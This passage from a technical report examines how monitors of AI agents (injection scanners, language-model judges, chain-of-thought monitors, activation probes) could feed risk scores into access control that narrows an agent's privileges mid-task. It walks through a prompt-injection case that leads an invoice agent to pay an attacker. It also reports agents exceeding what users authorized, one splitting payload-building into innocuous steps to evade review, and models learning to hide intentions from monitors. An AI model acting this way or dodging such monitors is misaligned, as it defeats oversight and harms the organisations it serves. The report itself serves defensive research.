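Many services don't receive the events. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 of those resources (4.5%) supported continuous access evaluation. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of support. Other companies can't add it directly to their own services because Microsoft provides no public interface for doing so. Even when a service supports it, software has to ask for it each time it requests a token. Someone who has stolen an ordinary refresh token can therefore request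 an access token that the events won't revoke. A misbehaving agent that can make its own token requests might be able to do the same.

### Checking every call instead

Alternatively, the service could check the token with the identity provider at every call. A standard called token introspection allows this, but Entra doesn't implement it. Insinuator reports that Microsoft considers an extra round trip for each call too much overhead at scale.

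The checks would slow a single agent only slightly. If a check took 50 milliseconds and the agent made a call every two seconds, each step would take 2.5% longer. The total load is a more serious concern. Microsoft (2026) says that since May, organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them. If all of them worked at once at that rate, they would generate 25 million checks a second, although most registered agents are presumably idle most of the time.

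However, the checks don't have to go to a central server. In ERNW's tests, rules about network location took effect instantly in every measurement. According to Microsoft's documentation, this is because Entra sends the rule to the service in advance. The service compares the address of each request with the rule, so it doesn't need a new message from Entra when the user moves. A company could do the same for an agent by running all the agent's tool calls through the company's own gateway and keeping the current list of privileges there. When the risk rises, the gateway would remove payments from the list, and the change would apply to the next call.

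This eliminates the delays from transmission and old tokens, but the monitor still needs time to detect a problem. If the gateway holds each call until the monitor has scored it, no call goes through unscored, but the agent has to wait every time. If the monitor runs alongside the agent and takes six seconds, three more calls go through before it can respond. A reasonable compromise would be to hold only calls that are hard to undo, such as payments.

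The gateway must also be the only route to the tools. Rose and colleagues require that all access to a resource go through an enforcement point. If the agent held the access token for the bank, it could contact the bank directly, and changes to the gateway's list would have no effect. Storing the token in the gateway would be safer, because the agent could then request a payment but would have no credential for making one.

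Checking access during a session can make a system less reliable. Rose and colleagues warn that if the policy engine or policy administrator becomes unreachable, the whole organization may be unable to work. An agent's gateway depends on its monitor in the same way, so the company has to choose in advance whether the agent stops or continues without checks when the gateway loses contact with the monitor. Letting the agent continue would give an attacker a reason to break that connection.

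### What Microsoft offers for agents

Microsoft has partly applied these ideas to agents. As of May 2026, its Entra ID Protection built a baseline of each agent's normal behavior and flagged departures from it. It could flag an agent for using unfamiliar resources, signing in unusually often, trying and failing to access something it had no permission for, or signing in on behalf of a user whose account looked risky. It could also flag an agent based on Microsoft's intelligence about known attacks or an administrator's confirmation that the agent was compromised.

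Microsoft listed all six detections as offline, meaning they came from later analysis rather than a check during the sign-in. The four that depend on the agent's own activity would probably have missed the attack on the invoice agent, because the agent used its normal sign-in, mailbox and payment system, had permission for everything it did, and acted on behalf of a user whose account was fine. These four detections would have been more useful if the hidden text had sent the agent looking through personnel files.

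An administrator can use the resulting risk level in Conditional Access, Entra's system of if-then rules. Its conditions for agents were still in preview in May 2026, meaning customers could try them before their full release. Microsoft's template for agents blocks any agent at high risk from all resources. The template starts in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked, so administrators can look for false alarms. They could presumably choose particular resources instead of all of them, but this would still be coarse, because it would cut off a whole application rather than, say, payments above $100.

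According to Microsoft, Entra evaluates Conditional Access rules when it issues or refreshes a token, and only some resources also respond to events in between. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes this response for workload identities, which are accounts for programs rather than people. Microsoft can revoke such an account's access when someone disables or deletes it or when its risk becomes high, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the main programming interface to Microsoft 365. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a supported application can lose access in minutes instead of keeping it until its token expires after 60 to 90 minutes. The application must be built for a single organization and must have requested a token that supports early revocation.

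In October 2026, Microsoft announced something closer to risk-adaptive authorization for agents. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented the new capabilities as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a licence for businesses, and a security system called Project Perception. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, the capabilities include permissions granted for each task, continuous risk scoring that tightens access as risk rises, and Guardian Agents meant to restrain other agents.

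Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, distinguishes three components. Dynamic Permissions starts an agent with little or no authority and grants it the permissions an approved task needs until the task ends. Dynamic Agent Risk assesses changes in the agent's behaviour and circumstances. Dynamic Conditional Access responds to that assessment by restricting access or requiring approval. Together they would cover most of the steps from a monitor's score to the next tool call.

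The Dynamic Permissions preview that Bradley found in the product on November 17 was more modest. It looked for agents with excessive permissions in supported applications and offered to correct those permissions. It also let administrators forbid combinations of roles, so that one agent could not both create an invoice and approve its payment. Many types of resource were unsupported, and some applications showed only the message "Unable to check". Bradley noted that the new page alone did not demonstrate the whole process Microsoft had described, and predicted that hardly anyone would use the preview in its current form.

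Microsoft (2026) announced another preview the same day. It extends a system that activates powerful roles only when needed to cover agents. Like Dynamic Permissions, it reduces an agent's authority before anything goes wrong. The table compares the features.

| Feature | Status | What it does to an agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous access evaluation for workload identities | Supported for Microsoft Graph | Revokes tokens of high-risk, disabled or deleted identities |
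| Agent risk detections | Preview, June 2026 | Set the risk level that other rules use |
| Rule blocking high-risk agents | Preview, May 2026 | Refuses new tokens |
| Temporary roles for agents | Preview, November 2026 | Limits how long the agent has a powerful role |
| Dynamic Permissions | Preview, November 2026 | Finds and corrects excessive permissions |
| Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced, autumn 2026 | Restrict access or require approval as risk rises |
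| Guardian Agents | Announced, October 2026 | Rein in other agents |

The features customers could try mostly set permissions in advance or blocked an agent completely. Microsoft had also announced that access would narrow in response to an agent's live behaviour, but Bradley could not yet see this working.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Zero-trust systems were developed largely to detect someone using another person's account. Typical warning signs are a strange location, an unapproved device, or a leaked password, and most of the events in CAEP concern sessions, credentials and devices. These signals help if someone steals an agent's token and uses it from elsewhere. They do little to detect prompt injection, where injected instructions cause the agent to misuse its own credentials from its usual server.

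The responses designed for people don't carry over well to agents either. When a person's sign-in looks risky, the system can ask for a second factor, such as a code from the person's phone. Microsoft lists multifactor authentication, device compliance, location conditions and session controls among the controls that don't apply to agents, because agents don't sign in interactively. That system can only respond by blocking the agent, so a false alarm stops the agent's work until a human intervenes.

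Giving agents an equivalent of a second factor wouldn't solve this, because it would only authenticate the agent, and the doubt is about what the agent should be authorized to do. If the invoice agent could prove its identity cryptographically, it could still do so after reading the hidden text, and the payment would still go to the attacker.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent that helps manage an organization's security into doing something the attacker had no permission to do. They also warned that such agents often authenticate with a simple key where a human would need a second factor. Their guide offers few defenses specific to this kind of trick, but it recommends regularly retuning automated systems to address mistaken decisions.

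The closest substitute for a second factor is to ask a human whether the agent should go ahead, as Microsoft's announced design does before actions with serious consequences. Unlike a code from a phone, this checks the action itself. But the person has to be available and know enough to judge. A clerk who sees only "Pay $4,800 to a regular supplier?" may well approve it, but probably won't if the request also shows that the account number is new and came from hidden text. The system can show those details only if a monitor has found them.

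## Which monitor outputs can serve as risk signals?

Five kinds of monitor output could serve as risk signals: counts of what an agent has done, labels recording that it has read untrusted data, scores from classifiers that scan its inputs for prompt injection, verdicts from language models that judge its behaviour, and scores from activation probes. They reach the policy decision point at different times and have different kinds of errors. Two rates describe most of these errors: the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Both rates depend on what the tester counts as a case, which may be one email, one tool call or a whole task.

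### Counts of actions

A gateway that handles all of an agent's tool calls can count them and compare the total with a limit before it lets the next call through. Counting takes almost no computation, and the result is easy to interpret because it is just the number of calls the agent has made, such as seven payments. Someone has to set the limit or, as in Du and colleagues' system, derive it from records of similar tasks. Counting does not catch harm that takes few steps, such as the single extra payment in the invoice batch.

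A system can also count a monitor's outputs. Auto mode, the blocking system in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, counts its own denials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it turns to the user after either three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the run.

On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, auto mode wrongly denied 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, the chance of it wrongly denying three given harmless calls in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. But over about 5,000 harmless actions, it would make twenty false denials on average. In a very long run, the total number of denials therefore depends on the session's length as well as the agent's behaviour. A limit on denials per hundred actions would avoid this.

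### Labels for untrusted data

A label records where data came from. When the invoice agent opens an email from outside the company, the software around it can label the session as having read untrusted data. The label is in place before the agent chooses its next action. Storing it takes almost no resources, but developers have to build the tracking into every tool.

The tracking has to follow individual pieces of data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, planted attacks in the product names of a simulated retailer's catalogue, because sellers on a real marketplace write those names. Tracking that labelled everything in the company's own database as trusted would miss such an attack.

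A complete label is always correct about exposure, but it doesn't distinguish between reading an attack and obeying it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing injection attacks. The agent met injected instructions in 240 runs and went on to make an unsafe tool call in 141 of them. As a prediction of harm, the label would have been wrong in the other 99 runs, or 41% of the time. Like Biba's low-water-mark rule, the label would also react to every invoice email, including harmless ones.

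Two research systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use information about where data came from to enforce fixed rules on what an agent may do with it. A risk-adaptive system could instead combine this information with other monitors' outputs. For example, a moderately suspicious score from another monitor might be enough to suspend payments if the agent has just read an outside email, but not if it has read only the ledger.

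### Scanning inputs for prompt injection

An injection scanner is a classifier that checks each tool output before the agent reads it. It sees the same hidden text in the nineteenth email that the agent would, and has a chance to detect it before any other monitor. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of open-source guardrails that Meta uses in production, including a scanner called Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the scanner comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny for a language model. It can examine only 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts must be split.

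*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% in Meta's own test, on data Meta has not released. Liu obtained much lower figures. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for benchmark tasks without an agent, then repeated the calls after planting attacks in the environment. The tests covered 15 scanners on AgentDojo, τ-bench (simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline) and BIPIA (a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks).

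The table gives results for five of the scanners. The second column shows the share of AgentDojo tasks in which the scanner, at its default threshold, flagged at least one harmless output. The remaining columns show detection rates after Liu adjusted each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Scanner | Harmless tasks flagged | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
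| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard looks like the best choice on BIPIA but misses nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. Liu attributed this difference to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The training data also contained most of the attack sentences that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the familiar ones and 55.8% of the unfamiliar ones, so having seen the wording did not help. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but that data did include examples of instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

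False positives were more predictable. A scanner that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, but its false positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Formatting caused some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from the outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. A company can easily measure a scanner's false positive rate before deployment by running the scanner over its own agent's logs.

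Scanners also missed most instructions to do a harmless but unrelated task. On BIPIA, none caught more than 39% of them except PIGuard, which was trained on such examples. These misses matter less for access control, because an agent that writes an unwanted poem, for example, hasn't misused its privileges.

### What a score means

Injection detectors can give seemingly harmless text the maximum score, so their scores may not be reliable probabilities even though they look like them. In Meta's examples, Prompt Guard 2 gives "Hello, world!" a score of 0.001 and an obvious prompt injection a score of 1.000. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output whose entire message was "Password updated."

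A typical classifier computes a raw number *z* and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Training adjusts *z* to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. At best, the scores then match frequencies in the training data, where half the examples may be attacks, so they may not be accurate for a real mailbox, where attacks are rare.

A score is calibrated if about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 really are harmful, and likewise for every other value. To check this, a company needs labelled cases that played no part in training. It groups them by score and counts the harmful ones in each group. Suppose 1,000 tool calls scored around 0.8 and 30 of them turned out to be harmful. The system should then treat a score of 0.8 as a probability of 0.03. With fewer cases, the company can fit a curve instead, choosing *a* and *c* so that the results match the observed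 frequencies as closely as possible:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *c*)))

If *a* is positive, this changes the values but not their order, so it can't fix a monitor that ranks harmless calls above harmful ones.

Harmful cases are scarce, so it is often more practical to calibrate only a threshold. This requires harmless cases alone. The company decides what false positive rate it can accept and sets the threshold high enough to meet it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how many cases this takes. Suppose the company puts the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If the true false positive rate at that threshold were above 5%, the chance of seeing no higher score in *m* cases would be less than 0.95^*m*. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

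*m* ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

The company therefore needs 59 cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The cases have to be independent, so 50 tool calls from one batch of invoices do not count as 50 cases.

Even a properly calibrated threshold can fail on new data. In one of Gao's experiments, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% flagged 18.7% of the harmless test cases. Gao calculated that a result at least this bad would have had a 0.2% probability if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

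A monitor can also flag less real traffic than its calibration predicted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make weapons of mass destruction. One classifier, set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, refused only 0.038% of real traffic. A company should therefore calibrate its monitor on its own agent's runs, and recalibrate when the tasks, tools or model change.

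### Language models as judges

A language model can judge whether an action fits what the user asked for, which a small scanner usually can't do. In auto mode, the judge is a version of Claude. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading files or editing inside the project folder, and the judge examines the rest before they run. It starts with a fast pass that produces a single token, yes or no, and leans toward blocking. The judge reasons about the action at length only if this pass flags it.

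The second pass greatly reduces false alarms but increases misses. The fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, compared with 0.4% for the two together. Adding the second pass raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true value of the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A flag that the second pass overrules could still serve as a weak risk signal, too uncertain to block an action but worth adding to the session's running estimate.

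Anthropic has since published better results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Separately, the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the judge.

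An outside test, reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave far less favourable results. It covered 253 actions from 128 scenarios based on routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some actions never reached the judge because fixed rules let them through, but the judge still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it. The testers varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do, so many cases were probably near the limit of what the user had authorized. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks, and disagreement about where that limit is may explain some of the difference in results.

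Anthropic's analysis of its judge's misses supports this explanation. In most of them, the judge recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Explicit privileges remove part of this problem, because the policy decision point can look up what the user has authorized instead of using a model to infer it.

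The judge's errors also depend on what information it receives. Auto mode gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own explanations and everything the tools returned. This prevents the agent from persuading the judge to make a bad decision and keeps injected text out of the judge's input. But it also means the judge can't determine where the details of an action came from. For the invoice agent, the judge would receive a request to process invoices and a payment of $4,800 to some account number. Every legitimate payment would look the same, since all the account numbers come from emails that the judge doesn't receive. A label on the account number, or a comparison with the accounts on file, would supply the missing information.

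LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs with the user's original goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports a detection rate of 83% at a false positive rate of 2.5%, again on Meta's private data. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental. Liu tried a simpler version, asking two general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters whether a tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best scanner caught.

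Some judges give only a verdict. Liu's judge also gave a numerical score, the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No", but this is only a probability for the model's next word, and it depends on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a judge detected between 11% and 93% of injected instructions depending on which of four prompts it used, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. A judge therefore needs to be recalibrated whenever its prompt changes.

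Judges are the most expensive of the five signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that using a model as capable as the agent to monitor every exchange could double the cost of running the agent. Auto mode keeps the cost down by skipping low-risk actions, usually stopping after one token, and reusing most of the first pass's computation in the second.

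### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may find a plan before the agent has carried out any of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments and found that in almost every setting, they did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. They also improved when the agent reasoned for longer or when the monitor had more computing time. The monitor can be a weaker model than the agent. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o effectively monitored the more capable o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks.

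Anthropic's auto mode judge did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's text and tool results. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, but the tasks differed. OpenAI's monitors mostly had to determine what had influenced a model or whether it was cheating, and the model's reasoning is direct evidence of that. Auto mode's judge has to decide whether the user authorized an action, and an agent that wrongly believes it has permission will give a sincere but misleading explanation.

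OpenAI summarizes its results with a score that multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases the monitor correctly clears. A monitor with a 90% detection rate would still score 0.81 even if it flagged one harmless case in ten. The score shows that reasoning contains useful information, but not whether a monitor could use it to remove privileges automatically.

Reasoning can also leave things out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even when a model has to write down a thought to reach its answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalizing a model for bad thoughts during training mostly taught it to hide its intentions.

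OpenAI has used this kind of monitoring on its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.4 reviewed the agents' reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to humans. IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of the traffic. It found one case in which an agent had split the work of building a payload into small steps so that none looked suspicious by itself. A monitor that judges one call at a time could easily miss that. But OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session only after it ended, too late to take away privileges during the task.

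### How activation probes work

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the raw score is a weighted sum:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The *x* values are the activations. Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe can produce a score after every token, including while the agent is still reading an email or writing a tool call.

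A linear probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe covering all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Gao measured no detectable delay for a single request when capturing the activations of an agent's model.

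In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe watches every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z* from the probe + 0.45 × *z* from the classifier

In a month of trials on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that a system combining a probe with a classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries, using about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on everything. The combination worked better than two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Google DeepMind has also put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that using a language model only when the probe was uncertain produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at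 about one-fiftieth of the cost.

### Why detectors misfire on long runs

These production systems monitor for misuse by people, mostly in conversations. An agent's run may contain hundreds of tool outputs, and the harmful part may be a single sentence. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones that were mostly harmless computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

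| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighting some tokens more | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

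Averaging a probe's scores over every token in a long prompt hides a short attack, because 100 tokens are only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the maximum score finds the attack, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger one. Averaging over short stretches and taking the highest average mostly avoids both problems. It helps less when the harm develops gradually. A probe that used this method missed 26.3% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

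False alarms add up over repeated checks in the same way. Gao points out that if a monitor with a 5% false positive rate checks a harmless task 10 times, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of such tasks, assuming independent errors. With 20 checks, this rises to 64%. Auto mode's 0.4% rate is much lower, but the invoice agent makes about 200 calls per batch, so on the same assumption 55% of harmless batches would include a false denial. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a denial. If each denial removed the agent's access to payments for the rest of the batch, a human would have to pay some of the invoices in more than half of all batches.

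A monitor can have a high AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality, and still miss most harmful cases when false alarms must be rare. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao trained a probe on an agent in AgentDojo to predict whether the agent would carry out an injected instruction it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92. Gao then set a threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed at least once. A version that examined only the last token caught two. Harmful attempts usually scored higher than harmless ones, but not higher than the few top-scoring harmless ones that determined the threshold.

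### Do probes detect the coming action?

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If only one set contains attacks, the probe may learn to recognize the presence of an attack rather than the agent's decision to go along with it. In Sinha's test, a probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others, including clean ones, distinguished attacked runs from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But its AUROC for predicting which of the 240 attacked runs would turn unsafe was only 0.672. In effect, the probe detected whether a run had been attacked, which the surrounding software could have labeled without access to the model.

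Sinha then trained another probe only on attacked runs, comparing those in which the agent obeyed the attack with those in which it didn't. Its AUROC was 0.853, up to two steps before the unsafe call. This suggests that some earlier probes failed because their training sets were poor, not because there was no signal. But a simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the visible text scored 0.855.

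Gao explains that activations can't contain more information than the text because the model computes them from the text by a fixed procedure. Anyone with the full text and the model could compute them again. A probe can still make the information easier to extract. On a test of recognizing high-stakes requests, adding a probe to a simple text classifier raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Adding a probe brought no improvement in the AgentDojo experiment. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared a probe with a language-model judge at the same false positive rate of 3.5%, and the probe caught 68.2% of injected instructions while the judge caught 46.0%. Probes are therefore useful more for their speed, low cost and different pattern of errors than for revealing what the agent intends.

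Probes also have practical drawbacks. Only someone who runs the model can access its activations, so a company that uses a model through a provider's API would depend on the provider to run the probe and share the score. A new version of the model has different activations, so the probe needs retesting and probably retraining. A clerk who has to approve a payment also can't tell from a score alone why the probe raised an alarm. *GateWatch* (2026) offers probes with human-readable rules, but an ordinary probe without them was more accurate.

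No published system appears to use a probe's score to narrow or revoke an agent's privileges. The closest systems respond in other ways. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a high score makes the agent reason about the possible attack before it continues. Auto mode scans tool outputs with what Anthropic calls a probe and adds a warning to the text the agent reads, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the probe uses activations. The production systems at Anthropic and Google determine whether a model should answer. Sinha also cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that uses a model's internal state as it fills in the details of a tool call to block unauthorized actions, rather than to narrow the agent's privileges.

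### How the signals compare

The table lists error rates each signal has achieved, but these come from different tests, so they can't be used to determine which signal is most accurate. "Automatic use" means changing an agent's access without asking a human.

| Signal | When it reports | Cost | Measured errors | Fitness for automatic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and limits | Before the next call runs | Almost none | Exact as a count; errors depend on the limit | Good for hard caps, poor at detecting attacks that take few steps |
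| Untrusted-data labels | When the agent reads the data | Almost none per call, but every tool needs tracking | Exact if tracking is complete; 99 of Sinha's 240 attacked runs stayed safe | Good for restricting a few dangerous privileges, too common to justify ending a task |
| Injection scanners | Before the agent reads the data | A small model run on each tool output | At 1% false positives, Prompt Guard 2 caught 58–69% and the best scanner 82–100% in Liu's agent tests | Reasonable after testing on the agent's own tool outputs |
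| Language-model judges | Before a call runs, or after the session | Up to the cost of the agent itself; much less with a fast first pass | 0.4% false positives and 11–17% misses in Anthropic's tests of auto mode; 81% misses in an outside test | Good for blocking single calls, risky for lasting restrictions based on one verdict |
| Activation probes | While the model reads or writes | Almost none, but needs access to the model's internals | 0.05% refusals in a chat system with a second classifier; 0–2 of 38 harmful cases caught in Gao's agent test | Good for triggering a closer check, unproven for removing privileges |

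## How does an uncertain score become a decision to remove a privilege?

The probability that a flagged task is compromised, meaning that the agent has begun to serve an attacker, depends on both the monitor's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all tasks that are compromised. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is compromised, and a monitor flags 90% of compromised tasks and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million tasks, 100 are compromised, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest tasks. The probability that a flagged task is compromised is therefore 90/10,089, or about 0.9%.

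Bayes' rule gives the probability *p* for any base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

People often leave *b* out when they estimate such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to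 70% at the stricter false positive rate reduces the share of genuine alarms only from two thirds to 58%.

Axelsson was mainly concerned with the security officer who investigates alarms. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. This doesn't happen with software that narrows an agent's privileges, so a large share of false alarms may be tolerable if each one does little harm. Each still does some harm, however, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For an agent with several privileges, there are options between these two extremes.

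### A cost rule for each privilege

Let *L* be the loss that removing a privilege would prevent if the task is compromised, and *C* the cost of removing it if the task is honest. Removal saves *pL* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the company should remove the privilege when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

This means *p* must be greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). The table applies the rule to the invoice agent after one alarm from the monitor described above, when *p* is 0.9%. All the amounts are invented. The figure for ending the session includes $1,000 for possible damage to the ledger.

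| Response | Loss prevented (*L*) | Cost to an honest task (*C*) | Probability needed | Worth doing at 0.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause payments | $5,000 | $10 | 0.20% | Yes |
| Stop outgoing mail | $2,000 | $5 | 0.25% | Yes |
| End the session | $8,500 | $200 | 2.3% | No |
| Cut off mail reading | $500 | $50 | 9.1% | No |

Pausing payments saves an average of $44.60 and costs $9.91. Cutting off mail reading saves $4.46 and costs $49.55, because an agent that can't read invoices can't do its job. Over 10,000 tasks, pausing payments would prevent an average loss of $4,500 and cost $1,000, because the company would needlessly pause them in about 100 honest tasks.

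A signal that is too weak to justify ending a session can therefore justify removing one dangerous privilege. Removing privileges also raises the probability needed to justify ending the session afterwards. Once the agent can neither pay nor send mail, ending its session prevents only the remaining $1,500 of loss and costs an honest task another $185, so the required probability is 11% rather than 2.3%.

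*L* and *C* change during a task. *L* covers only losses that the company can still prevent, so it falls once a fraudulent payment has gone through. *C* falls as the batch nears its end, because fewer invoices will have to wait. *L* also depends on how *p* is defined. If *p* is the probability that the agent has read an attack, then *L* has to be an average over the cases where the agent follows the attack and those where it ignores it.

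Putting a value on *L* is hard when the harm isn't a payment. *SoK (2025)*, a survey of how agents' permissions and trustworthiness diverge, rates an action by the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of reversing the action, and how far its effects could spread. It takes the highest rating as the risk. The three factors are a useful checklist, but the survey measures confidentiality in bits of leaked information and reversibility by the cost of restoring the system, so someone has to convert them to a common scale before comparing them. Taking the highest rating also gives an action that is bad in all three ways the same risk as one that is equally bad in only one.

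The cost rule assumes that the company must decide immediately, but sometimes the company can wait for more evidence. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), a survey of methods for noticing that a stream of data has changed, analyses a version of the problem with one penalty for each step of delay after the change and another for a false alarm. Under the survey's assumptions, the best policy is still to act once the probability crosses a fixed threshold, but the threshold is set to allow for what the next observation might reveal. Waiting makes sense if the agent is slowly collecting files it doesn't need, but makes little sense if its next call is a payment.

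### Adding up repeated alarms

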